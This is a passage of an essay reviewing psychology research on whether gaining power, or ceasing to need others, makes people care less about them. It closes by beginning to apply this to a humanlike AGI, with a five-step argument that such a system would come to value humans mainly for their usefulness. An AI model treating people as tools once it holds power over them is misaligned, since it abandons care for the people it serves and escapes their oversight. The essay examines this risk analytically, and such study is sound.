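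But a p-curve tests whether *all* the effects are exactly zero, as Replication Index's *What a Decade of P-Curve Tells Us About False-Positive Psychology* (2026) explains, and few critics need to claim that. Suppose only a fifth of the 270 effects were real, and the experiments on those had an 80 percent chance of detecting them. About 83 of the 270 p-values would then fall below 0.01, compared with 54 if none of the effects were real. That difference is enough to pass the test comfortably, even though four-fifths of the findings would be false.

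An average power of 84 percent would mean that far more than a fifth of the findings are real, but some experiments must be well below that average. An experiment with 42 people has an 84 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is larger than about 0.9, and the replication of the e-mail task found an effect of 0.03. A p-curve of the whole literature can't identify which experiments are unreliable. Because Galinsky and colleagues included only significant results, a null result like the one in Many Labs 3 could not count against the rest.

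A p-curve's result also depends on which findings it includes. Simmons and Simonsohn ran a p-curve on 34 studies of power posing, the idea that standing in an expansive posture changes people's hormones and behaviour, and found no good evidence for it. As Morey recounts in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, Cuddy, Schultz and Fosse then analysed 55 studies, including the original 34, and found clear evidential value. On their blog, Data Colada, the method's inventors attribute the disagreement to the choice of data and object to four added studies with extremely small p-values, some below one in a quadrillion.

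In *The inconsistency of p-curve*, Montoya, Kershaw and Jurgens (2024) tried every possible selection from the p-values reported in several published analyses. The conclusions changed so much with the selection that Montoya and colleagues think researchers should stop using p-curves to decide whether an effect exists. Galinsky and colleagues took most of their studies from two reviews of research on power, one of which Galinsky co-wrote, and added more recent papers. That is a sensible way to find well-known experiments, but reviewers probably cite clear successes more often than unclear results.

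Research on power posing also shows why different outcomes should be analysed separately. According to Data Colada, several teams have replicated the finding that expansive postures make people *feel* more powerful, and a p-curve of those effects suggests they are real. The evidence for changes in behaviour and hormones is much weaker. Power itself could likewise affect assertiveness but not perspective-taking, and an analysis that combined the two would still find evidential value.

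A p-curve also can't detect demand effects. If participants act selfishly because they think the experimenter expects it, the two groups really do differ, and the p-values will be small even if power itself had no effect.

Galinsky and colleagues' averages for particular outcomes may be more useful here than their p-curve, even though they acknowledge that leaving out null results biases the effect sizes upwards. In their data, people with low power were more likely to take others' perspectives. People with high power dehumanized others more, but they also stereotyped them less, whereas Fiske's account predicts that they would stereotype more. Power had almost no average effect on empathic accuracy. Since only significant results could enter the analysis, an average near zero probably means that power made participants worse at reading people in some experiments and better in others.

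## The view that power frees people to follow the goals they already have

Some psychologists think power makes people readier to act on whatever goal, role or personality trait is strongest at the time, so its effect on how they regard others varies. Once a supervisor controls her clerks' shifts, she will do more for them if she wants them to do well and make their lives worse if she resents them. If so, power could make some people better at reading others and the rest worse, which would explain the near-zero average effect on empathic accuracy.

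In *Why power makes people bolder*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business, the management researcher Tyler Sabey says "Power is like caffeine" because it enhances what would normally be there. This view is harder to test than it sounds, because researchers have to find out what goals people had before they gained power.

### Situated focus theory

The best-developed version of this view is situated focus theory, which the psychologist Ana Guinote proposed in 2007. According to the theory, people with little power tend to pay attention to everything in front of them, whether or not it matters, while people with power focus on what is relevant to their current goal and neglect the rest, so they can decide quickly.

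A supervisor trying to clear a backlog of orders may notice which clerks are slow but miss that one of them is upset. If her task the next morning is to find out why clerks keep quitting, the theory predicts that she will notice a good deal about how the same clerks feel, because she now has a different goal, even though her power is the same.

Guinote discusses a 2008 experiment in which participants described either a working day or a day of leisure, then read information about work and social life. Powerful participants changed what they paid attention to more than powerless ones did. They concentrated on the work information if they had described a working day and on the social information if they had described a day of leisure.

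The goals can come from a job, the task at hand, a person's character or a passing state such as hunger. In a tasting task, hungry participants ate more if they had power. Guinote thinks job goals usually take priority, and cites a survey in which business managers in 15 countries consistently ranked growth of the business first. So the view doesn't imply that power is harmless on average. If power strengthens job goals, and most managers' main goal is growth, then power will often strengthen a goal for which employees matter mainly as labour.

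Power could free people to follow their existing goals in two ways. It might only remove obstacles, so that a supervisor who always wanted to shout at her clerks can now do so safely. Or it might also make her want things more. Guinote defends the second idea, arguing that power changes people's motivation. She cites evidence that powerful people persist longer at difficult tasks and are less easily distracted. The two ideas predict the same behaviour in most experiments, so I will treat them together until the difference matters.

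### Professors, judges and the people who write to them

The best-known evidence that power can improve attention to subordinates is in Overbeck and Park's *When Power Does Not Corrupt*. They object to Fiske's view that a boss can safely ignore her staff. Even a chief executive has to behave as people expect someone in her role to behave, or the board may remove her and her staff may stop following orders. Doing the job well usually requires knowing something about the people under her.

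In the first experiment, 82 students played either a professor or a student, assigned at random, in an exchange of e-mails. Participants believed that they were writing to four people in the opposite role, but a computer program supplied prewritten messages. "Students" made requests, and "professors" decided on them. Each correspondent had a distinct personality. The irresponsible one, for example, left an assignment until the last minute and then couldn't meet on Friday afternoon because he was playing golf.

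Both groups read the same 24 facts about their correspondents, 12 of which were relevant to the requests. Overbeck and Park then tested how well participants individuated the correspondents, meaning noticed and remembered what set each one apart. Professors remembered an average of 5.76 relevant facts and students 1.59, a very large difference (d of about 1.6). Professors were also better at matching facts to people and at telling the four personalities apart.

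There were two objections: playing a professor might be more fun for a student than playing a student, and only the professors needed the information to make a decision. The second experiment therefore had 84 people play judges or attorneys. The attorneys had to summarize each judge's reply and plan what to do next, but the judges still did better.

The third experiment gave 86 people extra work. Judges had to decide how to run the court, for example how to cover for a retiring colleague, while attorneys only summarized the decisions. This time the judges remembered more relevant facts about the attorneys but were no better at matching facts to people. The table shows the percentage of relevant facts each group remembered and matched correctly.

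| Experiment | Remembered, high power | Remembered, low power | Matched, high power | Matched, low power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors and students | 48 | 13 | 71 | 39 |
| Judges and attorneys | 45 | 21 | 70 | 52 |
| Judges and attorneys, with court business | 78 | 59 | 86 | 85 |

Overbeck and Park conclude that powerful people with duties to an organization remember what happened but lose track of who did it. In another study, they had participants rehearse digits to keep them busy, and the powerful kept their advantage. They infer that the content of the extra work matters more than the amount.

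The percentages give some reason to doubt this conclusion. Judges with court business improved at matching facts to people, from 70 to 86 percent, and lost their advantage only because the attorneys improved much more. To make time for the court business, Overbeck and Park had cut the correspondents from four to three and the e-mails from twelve to six, which probably made the test easier. When both groups get about 85 percent right, there is little room for a difference to show. A better test would have given court business to half the judges and kept the e-mails the same for everyone.

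The judges did shift some of their effort. They said 47 percent of their concern went to the court business, compared with 36 percent for the attorneys. They also spent an average of 231 seconds on each e-mail task, while attorneys spent 562. Yet the judges remembered more, so the time people spend on someone may be a poor measure of how much they learn about them.

Overbeck and Park returned to the subject in 2006 and varied whether participants had goals centred on people or on products. Guinote cites this work among several studies in which powerful people adjusted their attention to the task more than powerless people did. Varying the goal is a better test of her theory than giving participants extra work.

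None of the three e-mail experiments had a neutral group, so having power may have improved people's memory or lacking it may have made them give up. Remembering that a man plays golf is also different from knowing how he felt when his request was refused, or caring about it. Overbeck and Park themselves give an example of this in Ann Hopkins, who sued the accounting firm Price Waterhouse for sex discrimination. They argue that her superiors knew her perfectly well as an individual. Her superiors objected to her because she did not behave as they thought a woman should.

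### Concern for others before and after power

If power strengthens existing inclinations, it should make considerate people more considerate and selfish people more selfish. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh tested this in 2001 by comparing people with a communal orientation, who respond to what others need, and people with an exchange orientation, who expect a fair return for what they give. One of their methods was a word search containing words related to power, such as "authority", which could bring power to mind without asking participants to write an essay about it.

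According to Guinote, power made exchange-oriented people act more in their own interest and communal people act more for the benefit of others. Overbeck and Park put the second result more cautiously, saying that communal people were less likely to distribute rewards unfairly. The difference matters because power may have made communal people more generous than they would otherwise have been, or they may only have resisted its corrupting influence.

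Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall applied a similar idea to reading people in 2009. They found that participants with high power judged others more accurately than participants with low power, the opposite of what Galinsky's experiment with faces would suggest. Participants who took on an empathic style of leadership were also more accurate than those who took on an egoistic one. The leadership result is better evidence for the view, because a general improvement in accuracy would be another fixed effect of power.

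In 2011, Côté and colleagues tested a more precise version of the prediction, that concern for others would be more closely linked to empathic accuracy among people with power. Their results supported it. In one experiment, encouraging participants to be concerned about others improved their accuracy only if they had also been led to feel powerful. On this account, power leads a supervisor to put more effort into understanding her clerks only if she cares about them.

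This is some of the strongest evidence for the view, because the researchers measured or created the concern instead of inferring it from later behavior. Evidence from real leaders is weaker. Guinote cites a study of 73 organizations in which chief executives with a stronger sense of social responsibility led more ethically. We would expect this if power strengthened their sense of responsibility, but also if responsible people behave responsibly with or without power.

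How people think about their power may matter too. In three studies with 926 people, those who thought of power as something others had entrusted to them were more inclined to take other people's perspectives than those who thought of it as a personal achievement. A supervisor who remembers that her clerks recommended her for the job may feel that she owes them something.

### Power without respect

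An inclination can also come from the job itself. *The destructive nature of power without status* (Fast, Halevy and Galinsky, 2012) suggests that people resent doing a job that nobody respects, and that power lets them take that resentment out on others. Its examples include airport security staff and clerks who approve expenses.

In one experiment, 213 undergraduates were told that they would work with another student at an imaginary consulting firm. Some were "Idea Producers", a role that other students supposedly admired, and the rest were "Workers", who did menial jobs such as checking for typos. Everyone then chose tasks that their partner would have to complete to enter a draw for $50. Participants with low power knew that their partner could remove them from the draw if he or she disliked the tasks. Participants with high power faced no such risk.

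Five of the ten available tasks were demeaning, such as barking like a dog three times or saying "I am filthy" five times. Participants with power but low status chose 1.12 of these on average, compared with 0.67 for participants with both power and status (d of about 0.4). Status made no significant difference among participants with low power.

The pattern fits the view, but the evidence is modest. The test of whether status mattered more among the powerful gave a p-value of 0.03, and even the harshest group chose only about one demeaning task in five. Fast and colleagues did not measure resentment and acknowledge that something else may have motivated the participants. The low-power group had a simple reason to be careful, because a humiliated partner could cost them a chance at $50.

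A follow-up, *Lacking status hinders prosocial behavior among the powerful*, found a similar pattern in helping. In a survey of 78 American workers and an experiment with 142 people, lacking status was associated with less helping among people with high power but not among people with low power. This makes the original result more believable, although both samples were small for detecting such a pattern.

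Hadar, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*, found that respect can discourage people from helping someone when helping would be unpopular. This qualifies the studies above, which might suggest that respect makes powerful people kinder. In experiments with 824 people in total, participants in high-power roles were more likely than those in high-status roles to help or prevent harm when doing so would hurt their reputation. In another study of 150 people, those who felt more powerful gave away more in an anonymous dictator game, while those who felt they had more status gave less.

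Hadar and colleagues also studied 1,135 Twitter users and found that those with higher status took longer to speak up for others. Someone whose status depends on being liked has more to lose by speaking up. A supervisor whose team adores her may hesitate to report a popular clerk for bullying, whereas one who controls the team's pay risks less by annoying them.

This also complicates Blader and colleagues' finding that status improves perspective-taking. A respected person may understand very well what others think and therefore avoid a kind act that others would disapprove of. However, most of Hadar and colleagues' comparisons were between power and status, and these don't show that people with power help more than people with neither.

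### What the combined studies show

A 2015 meta-analysis combined studies of how power, dominance and social class relate to accuracy in perceiving other people. Dominant people were no more or less accurate overall. But accuracy tended to be higher in people whose dominance was empathic and responsible, and lower in people whose dominance was egoistic and aggressive. This difference is close to what the view predicts, although dominance is a personality trait and many dominant people have no power.

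People given a higher position in experiments remembered others' words better, as in the e-mail experiments. In live conversations, people in higher positions were worse at working out what others' behaviour meant, but problems with the methods put this result in doubt. One difficulty with live conversations is that accuracy depends on both people. If a clerk hides his annoyance from his supervisor, she will seem bad at reading faces even if nobody else could have read his.

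*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 effects from experiments that briefly made people feel powerful or powerless and then measured behaviour such as helping, donating and cooperating. Power had no clear overall effect. Across 14,871 people, the average effect was -0.08 on a scale very similar to Cohen's d, with a 95 percent interval from -0.26 to 0.11. The effect did not differ significantly between experiments that gave participants a role and those that asked them to remember or imagine having power.

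This average could hide large effects in opposite directions. Zhu and colleagues found that about 94 percent of the variation in the results reflected real differences rather than chance. From their estimates, the true effects have a standard deviation of

√(0.15 + 0.30) ≈ 0.67.

If the effects follow a bell curve, 95 percent of them lie between about -1.4 and 1.2, and roughly 45 percent are positive. So power may have made people much more helpful in some experiments and much less helpful in others. These mixed results are very different from the failed replication of the sarcastic e-mail task.

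Visibility and the type of appeal seemed to explain some of the variation between experiments. Power increased helpful behaviour by 0.75 when other people could see it, but the estimate was -0.37 when nobody could (the interval just included zero). Power also increased helpful behaviour by 0.72 when the appeal stressed benefits to the helper, but had no clear effect when it stressed benefits to others (-0.07). Zhu and colleagues think powerful people care more about their own goals and reputations, so they help when it serves those goals.

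The result for visible behaviour is less reliable than it looks. It rests on ten effects, four of which appear to come from two experiments counted twice, once from a Chinese thesis and once from an English article, since the titles, sample sizes and proportions of women match. These four are also among the largest effects, ranging from 0.94 to 1.89. The other six still average about 0.6, but they come from only two papers.

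The list of effects contains other apparent errors. More than twenty of the 106 effects lie outside their own confidence intervals, in most cases because the effect and its interval have opposite signs. If the mistakes are in the intervals, the average is unaffected, but if some of the effects have the wrong sign, the average could change noticeably. I trust the exact average less than the finding that results vary widely.

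The largest meta-analysis, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), led by Sabey, combined 1,712 effects from 269,534 participants. It found good support for the theory that power makes people readier to pursue rewards and less worried about threats. Power was more strongly linked to the approach side of the theory than to the inhibition side, and it affected behaviour largely through people's feelings. This last finding fits poorly with Guinote's view, which puts more weight on goals than on pleasant feelings.

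The meta-analysis tested eight outcomes: attention to rewards and to threats, automatic and controlled thinking, positive and negative feelings, and disinhibited and inhibited behaviour. It did not test perspective-taking, empathic accuracy or objectification. Some studies of perspective-taking might count as studies of controlled thinking, but an average for controlled thinking would not show whether power makes people worse at seeing other viewpoints. The meta-analysis is therefore not evidence that power makes people misunderstand others or treat them as tools.

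It is also only indirect evidence for Sabey's comparison with caffeine. According to the W. P. Carey School of Business, his review links power both to helping and speaking up and to aggression and sexual harassment. We would expect this pattern if power strengthened different inclinations in different people, but also if it made everyone a little less restrained, so that the same supervisor gave more praise and shouted more often. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know what each person was like before gaining power.

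### Whether any result could count against the view

One worry about this view is that it can explain any behaviour. Whether a powerful person is kind or cruel, its defenders can say that a matching goal must have been active. *Gratitude mediates the effects of power on prosociality* (2025) reports an experiment with 199 people in which having power made them more grateful than lacking it, and gratitude made them readier to return favours. But Zhu and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Inesi, Gruenfeld and Galinsky that found nearly the opposite. Powerful participants in that study suspected that others had helped them for selfish reasons, which made them less grateful and less ready to return the favour. A defender could say that different goals were active in the two studies, but this would explain the results only if we could identify those goals independently of the behaviour.

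The view does make predictions when researchers measure or set the goal first. Suppose one supervisor scores +2 on inclination to help clerks and another scores -2. If power multiplies each inclination by 1.5, the scores become +3 and -3. The average is still zero, but the gap has grown from 4 to 6. A researcher who compared only averages would conclude that power had no effect, while one who had measured the supervisors' inclinations beforehand would see that it had affected both.

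If power strengthens different inclinations in different people, then powerful people should vary more than powerless people. Researchers can test this with data they already have. Guinote reports a 2002 experiment in which observers watched videos of people introducing themselves and working together, without knowing who had power. The observers saw more variety in personality among members of the powerful group, as the view predicts.

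The results of the e-mail experiments are less clear. In the first experiment, professors' scores for remembering relevant facts varied more than students' scores (standard deviations of 3.28 and 1.77). But the students remembered so little that their scores could hardly vary, and on the matching test the students' scores varied slightly more than the professors'.

If power multiplies the effect of people's existing inclinations, it should also make the average person more helpful in situations where most people are inclined to help, and more selfish where most are inclined to be selfish. Guinote describes a study in which five-year-olds with a higher rank gave fewer stickers to a child in need, including when the experimenters had assigned the rank. This fits the view if most five-year-olds would rather keep their stickers, which is plausible. To check, researchers would need to see what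 children do without any rank, and predict the effect of rank before running the experiment.

The results on appeals for help are harder for defenders to explain. If power strengthened whatever goal a situation brought to mind, appeals that stressed the needs of others should have made powerful people more helpful, but Zhu and colleagues found an increase only for appeals to self-interest. Defenders could reply that people can hear about a goal without adopting it, and the estimate for appeals to others' needs rests on only six effects. Still, the pattern suggests that power may strengthen selfish goals more readily than unselfish ones. The generosity that Hadar and colleagues found in the anonymous dictator game is evidence against this, though that result was correlational.

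Testing the view properly also takes a lot of people. To show that power affects kind and unkind people differently, a researcher has to compare two differences, and the result is twice as uncertain as a single difference in a sample of the same size. Detecting an equally large effect therefore takes about four times as many participants, so an experiment with 200 people is only as sensitive as an ordinary comparison with 50. This is a reason to be careful with the results on status and demeaning tasks, and with other small studies that depend on a combination of power and personality.

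It seems safe to say that the effects of power depend on people's goals, but much less certain that power strengthens good and bad goals equally. Situated focus theory also predicts that powerful people will neglect anyone irrelevant to their current goal, and will do so more than powerless people would. A supervisor intent on fixing a jammed conveyor belt may walk past a clerk in tears, even if she was kind to him an hour earlier, when her task was to ask how he was getting on.

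## Whether people care less about those they no longer need

People who gain power often stop needing others at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of these affects how they treat people. The supervisor who walks past a crying clerk while she fixes the conveyor belt will still need him tomorrow. If she bought machines that did all of his work, she might never need him again. If feeling powerful is the cause, a short essay about power might be enough to produce the effect. If no longer needing others is the cause, the essay should do very little, and the effect could be much larger in someone who needed nobody.

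### Emerson's rule

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling anyone powerful without saying over whom. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and argued that

power of A over B = dependence of B on A.

B depends more on A the more B wants something A can provide, and less the more easily B could get it elsewhere. Any burden of going elsewhere, such as a longer journey to another job, also increases B's dependence. B's power over A is determined in the same way by A's dependence on B, and A's power advantage is A's power over B minus B's power over A.

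Emerson did not give an exact formula for dependence, but one simple measure is what each side would lose if the relationship ended. Suppose a worker earns £600 a week. His best alternative job pays £350 and would cost him £50 more in travel, which leaves £300, so losing his current job would cost him £300 a week. His employer makes £200 a week from his work and could make £150 from a replacement, so losing him would cost her £50 a week. Her power advantage is £300 - £50 = £250 a week.

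Then a rival warehouse opens and offers him £580, though he would spend £30 more on travel. Leaving would now cost him only £50, and the employer's advantage disappears, although her wealth and job title haven't changed. The table shows two other ways the original situation could change.

| Situation | Worker's weekly loss if they part | Employer's weekly loss if they part | Employer's power advantage |
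|---|---|---|---|
| Original | £300 | £50 | £250 |
| A rival offers him £580 | £50 | £50 | £0 |
| Pay in his alternative job falls by £50 | £350 | £50 | £300 |
| A machine could do his work just as profitably | £300 | £0 | £300 |

The employer has the same advantage in the last two rows, but only the machine stops her from needing the worker.

Emerson thought unequal relationships were unstable, because the stronger side tends to use its advantage and the weaker side then looks for ways to reduce it. The worker could learn to want the job less or find other work. He could also flatter his employer so that she values having him around, or join with other workers, as in a strike, so that she can't replace him. But a strike would do little to an employer who can replace all the workers with machines.

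Emerson counts any satisfaction as a goal, including love and company, so by his definition a father who wants his baby to be happy depends on the baby. If caring about someone is a way of depending on them, then it is true by definition that people don't care about those they don't depend on. The claim is only interesting if it is about needing people for other things, such as labour, money or safety.

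### From dependence to distance

Emerson's rule is about what people can make each other do. Magee and Smith's social distance theory connects this to how people feel about each other. It holds that when two people depend on each other unequally, the one with more power feels more distant. Foulk, De Pater and colleagues (2019), in *It's lonely at the bottom (too)*, explain that this is because people want to be close to others when they feel that they need each other. A supervisor who needs her clerks less than they need her has less reason to seek them out, so she feels less close to them.

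Magee and Smith use this distance to predict how power affects people's emotions, their openness to influence, and how they infer and respond to others' thoughts. They also expect powerful people to think more abstractly. For example, a supervisor who felt distant from her clerks might think about "weekend cover", while one who felt closer to them would think about which clerk would miss his daughter's birthday.

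*Power Increases Social Distance* (Lammers, Galinsky and colleagues, 2012) reported five experiments supporting the claim that power creates distance, for which there had been little direct evidence. But Live Science's *Power Leads to Illusions of Closeness* describes research in which people who felt more powerful from day to day tended to feel closer to various people in their lives. Confident, sociable people may score high on both measures. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that feeling powerful is enough to make people distant. It fits better with the dependence explanation, because a person can feel very influential among friends whom she needs.

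Research by Foulk and colleagues is a problem for the dependence explanation. In a workplace field experiment and two experiments with imagined situations, they found that making people feel *powerless* made them feel less close to others. Employees who felt powerless helped less, avoided their colleagues more and were more withdrawn at home. They wanted less contact with others and expected others to have little interest in them.

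Powerless people need others the most but did not feel closest to them, so need does not simply produce closeness. Similarly, Schaerer and colleagues found more objectification on both sides of unequal relationships than between equals. Perhaps inequality itself creates distance, or perhaps people want to be close to those they need but give up when they expect to be rejected.

### Experiments that varied dependence directly

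The best evidence that dependence matters comes from Neuberg and Fiske's *Motivational Influences on Impression Formation* (1987). In three experiments, participants expected to meet a young man who had once been in hospital with schizophrenia. They formed an impression of him from a written profile or a videotape.

In the first experiment, some participants expected their results on a short task to depend on a man labelled "schizophrenic". They based their impressions on his particular qualities, even in conditions where people usually rely on the label, and spent more time on information about those qualities. The second experiment showed that a more positive impression of him did not by itself explain the extra attention. It also showed that dependence made no difference when participants knew only the label.

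In the third experiment, Neuberg and Fiske varied whether participants had the goal of forming an accurate impression, and kept dependence the same. This goal also led people to study the man's qualities and rely less on the label.

These results support Fiske's argument that people pay attention to those they depend on. Because the experiments varied dependence and not feelings of power, they also suggest that dependence can matter by itself. But the third experiment shows that people can pay attention to someone they don't need. A supervisor who needed nothing from her clerk might still study him because she was curious or wanted to be fair.

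Needing someone can also make people less accurate about them. Stevens and Fiske (2000), in *Motivated impressions of a powerholder*, studied how powerless people saw someone with power over them. Participants who depended on the powerful person for a short task paid attention to information that contradicted their expectations. Participants waiting for that person to evaluate them also noticed negative information, but they explained it away and rated the person favourably. So a clerk who has resigned and no longer cares about his annual review may see his supervisor more clearly than he did before.

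None of these experiments measured concern. People can pay close attention to someone they depend on without caring about that person, just as a sailor studies the weather because his life depends on it. People may also treat someone well only because they need that person's agreement. In *In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members' Decision-Making Behavior*, participants who had gained power by reporting false numbers gave away less money than others when the receiver had to accept the division. When the receiver could veto it, the dishonest participants made larger offers to avoid rejection.

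If the receivers had lost their veto, the dishonest participants would probably have treated them worse, but not because they had stopped caring. People can treat those they need well without caring about them, so someone who treats others badly once she no longer needs them may never have cared. This matters for extrapolation because someone who does care about others might treat them much the same after she stops needing them.

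### Power over people and freedom from people

We can also compare the two explanations by separating control over others from freedom from their influence. *Differentiating Social and Personal Power*, a 2009 paper by Lammers, Stoker and Stapel, uses a large field study and an experiment to argue that control ties people to others while freedom makes them independent. If so, independence could explain why freedom led to more stereotyping than control, both in that paper and in Mayiwar and Lai's replication. But Stapel's involvement is a reason not to rely on the original, and the replication only partly succeeded.

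*Effects of social vs. personal power on universal dimensions of social perception* (2023) later found a more complicated pattern. In its experiment, 377 people gave their impressions of either poor people or rich people. Freedom from others strengthened stereotypes about how warm the group was, while control over others strengthened stereotypes about how competent it was. If this is right, independence and control can both make people rely on stereotypes.

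### Whether more power has a stronger effect

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues varied how much power people had and paid them according to the leaders' choices. Their first experiment involved 478 people from a Swiss business school, and they randomly chose 162 of them to be leaders. Each leader had one or three followers, who sat in the same room but did not know who their leader was.

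With one follower, the leader started with 220 points and the follower with 190. The leader could leave the points unchanged, give up 10 so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 with the follower losing 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, in which they gained 150 points and their followers lost 180 in total. The table shows the estimated percentage of leaders who enriched themselves at the group's expense.

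| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39 | 59 |
| Three followers | 61 | 78 |

Leaders with more power clearly made more selfish choices. The differences can't be explained by leaders no longer needing their followers, since no leader in any of the four groups needed anything from them to begin with.

Bendahan and colleagues think that breaking a social norm has a psychological cost, and that power lowers it. In their model, a leader's satisfaction is

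money earned - *c* × (amount taken beyond what the norm allows),

where *c* is the cost in guilt of each extra unit. If a leader earns 5 points for each unit she takes and feels 6 points' worth of guilt, she stops at the norm. If power lowers her guilt to 4, she keeps taking.

But leaders could have made the same choices without any change in their guilt. If breaking the norm makes a leader feel as bad as losing 100 points would, however much she takes, she will refuse the 50 points and accept the 150. The number of followers also affected how much each one lost. The 50-point option took 60 points from a single follower but only 20 from each of three, which may have felt less cruel.

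The experiment is therefore better evidence about what powerful people do than about how they feel. They take more when they can gain more or spread the harm across more people. This alone is worrying, because great power usually makes both easier.

The second experiment followed 168 leaders through three stages of five decisions each. Beforehand, all participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3 percent named the selfish option. The researchers told everyone these results. In the second stage, 72 of the leaders received two more followers, and in the third they received the 150-point option.

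Among these leaders, the estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 percent to 25 percent and then to 39 percent. The first increase was not quite statistically significant, so the clearest change came with the more tempting option. Among the other leaders, the figures were 14, 13 and 15 percent, so there is no sign that holding the same power for longer made people more selfish. However, fifteen decisions in a laboratory are a poor guide to the effects of years in office.

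Many leaders broke their own standards. Among leaders who had not called the selfish option responsible, 81 percent of those with extra power chose it at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53 percent of the others. Leaders who scored higher on honesty chose less selfishly at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of gaining power.

### People who gain or lose real power

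Managers have held power for much longer than people given it in a laboratory experiment. *Power Can Increase Stereotyping* reports that hotel managers paid less attention than their subordinates to what made a person distinctive. When judging whether someone from another group suited a job, managers, unlike subordinates, also relied on whether the job fitted the stereotype of that group. The result agrees with Fiske's argument, but it could also reflect the kind of people who become managers, a problem Sturm and Antonakis see in much field research.

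Voters and employers also affect who rises. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, players elected representatives to play a game in which everyone could contribute to a common good. Representatives who were re-elected after the first game had contributed less than those who lost. Selfish players gave 71 percent of their votes to selfish candidates, while fair players gave 79 percent to fair ones. Someone who saw only the winners might conclude that office had made them selfish.

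Following people over time helps to show whether leaders already differed from other people before they gained power or changed afterwards. Asselmann, Holst and Specht (2023), in *Longitudinal bidirectional associations between personality and becoming a leader*, used a long-running German survey to compare 2,683 leaders with 33,663 other people. According to *First risk-prone, then self-confident*, an article from the Berlin science park Adlershof, nearly all the traits that had increased in the years before a promotion decreased after it, and only self-confidence rose. So some of the differences between leaders and other people appeared before the leaders gained power.

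*Can Becoming a Leader Change Your Personality?* describes two studies that compared promoted employees with similar employees who were not promoted. The new leaders became slightly more conscientious, apparently because their jobs demanded it. This doesn't suggest that leadership corrupted them, but a conscientious manager can still treat people as tools.

Close elections offer a better comparison, because narrow winners and narrow losers are probably much alike. When researchers had Zambian politicians from both groups play experimental games, those who held office were more inclined to return favours. However, politicians in office still need other people's votes and cooperation.

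Term limits are a closer test, because legislators who can't run for re-election keep their power for the rest of the term but no longer need the voters. In US states, such legislators sponsor fewer bills, do less committee work and miss more votes, even compared with their own earlier records. The drop in bills is concentrated in states that ban them from the office for life, rather than in those where they can return later and so still have a reason to please voters.

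Politicians in their last term no longer need voters to re-elect them, and they do less for those voters. This is the nearest thing to evidence about people who stop needing those under their power, but it doesn't show that the politicians care less. They may have worked hard earlier only to win votes, as the dishonest players made larger offers only to avoid a veto. They may also be spending their last term looking for another job.

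### Feeling responsible for people who depend on you

In *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?*, Tost (2015) argues that structural power, meaning control over resources, can make people more responsive to others. She doubts that it reliably makes them feel powerful. A new manager, for example, may control her team's pay and still feel powerless.

Tost expects people who hold real power and also feel powerful to become readier to act, as approach-inhibition theory says. She expects that they also tend to feel responsible for others, which makes them pay more attention to those people's views and needs. She suspects that the usual methods hide this second effect. A likely reason is that a student who has written an essay about power has nobody in her care, so she may feel bold without feeling responsible.

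If Tost is right, how much a powerful person cares about others depends partly on how much they need her, not only on how much she needs them. A night nurse needs very little from an unconscious patient, but she may keep checking on him because he depends on her completely. Someone whom everybody needed could therefore feel more responsible than anyone else, even if she needed nobody.

Bendahan's experiments count against an optimistic reading of this argument. The leaders had real control over people in the same room, and in the second experiment they had just heard what a responsible leader should do, but more power still made them more selfish. Tost could fairly reply that people are unlikely to feel much responsibility for anonymous strangers in a short game. Also, among the leaders with extra power who had not called the selfish option responsible, 48 percent chose that option less than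 half the time.

### Results that would decide the matter

A good experiment would vary power and dependence separately. Researchers could randomly give some supervisors control over their clerks' pay, and also randomly make some supervisors' bonuses depend on the clerks' work. If feeling powerful reduces concern, supervisors who control pay should care less about their clerks, whether or not their bonuses depend on the clerks' work. If not needing people reduces concern, supervisors with fixed bonuses should care less, even if they control nobody's pay and don't feel more powerful.

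Magee and Smith's theory predicts something slightly different, because it is about *unequal* dependence. It implies that the employer in the earlier example would become equally distant whether the worker's other options got worse or the employer bought the machine, since her advantage is £300 either way. If need alone matters, only buying the machine should make her more distant.

The researchers would have to measure concern in a way that brought the supervisors no benefit, for example by letting them help a clerk anonymously after the work had ended. They should also let the supervisors and clerks work together for some time before removing the need, because affection can outlast need, as it does in the many adults who love their parents long after they stop needing them. Neuberg and Fiske compared people who needed a stranger with people who had never needed him, so they did not test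 what happens when a need ends.

So far, the evidence on attention favors the dependence explanation. Writing about power changes how people feel but not whom they need, and Ebersole and colleagues found that it had almost no effect on perspective-taking among nearly 3,000 people. When Neuberg and Fiske changed whom people needed, people's attention changed too. There is far less evidence about concern, and it doesn't strongly favor either explanation.

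The effects of very large differences in power are even harder to judge. *Rival or comrade* (Feenstra, Oedzes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 339 studies of how power affects the way people treat others. Only 56 measured power that people already had, without also manipulating it, and some of those asked only how powerful people felt. In 206 of the 339, the researchers specified the power of the person they were studying but not the other person's, so we can't tell how unequal the two were.

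Even in Bendahan's second experiment, a leader could do no more than take 60 points, worth $1.20, from each of three people per round. An employer who can evict a family has much more power, and a dictator has more still.

The first experiment at least tested several levels of power, which allows some extrapolation. The share of leaders who chose selfishly rose from 39 percent to about 60 percent with one of two additions to their power, and to 78 percent with both, so each addition multiplied the odds of a selfish choice by about 2.3. Two more additions with the same effect would bring the share to about 95 percent. But if a fifth of people would refuse however much power they had, the share would level off at 80 percent. The results are compatible with both possibilities.

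## The view that a powerful humanlike AGI would treat humans as tools

Psychologists' findings about powerful people might also apply to a humanlike AGI, because its motives would resemble ours. The worry is that it would care about people at first but later value them only for what they could do for it.

### The argument in five steps

Different writers have made parts of this argument, often for other purposes. Put together, it goes like this:

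1. The AGI has social drives like those of humans, such as sympathy and a wish for approval.
2. Those drives respond to power as human ones do, so its concern for people weakens as it gains power over them and stops needing them.
3. The AGI's abilities give it lasting power over people.
4. Nothing makes it need people again.
5. So it comes to value people mainly for their usefulness.

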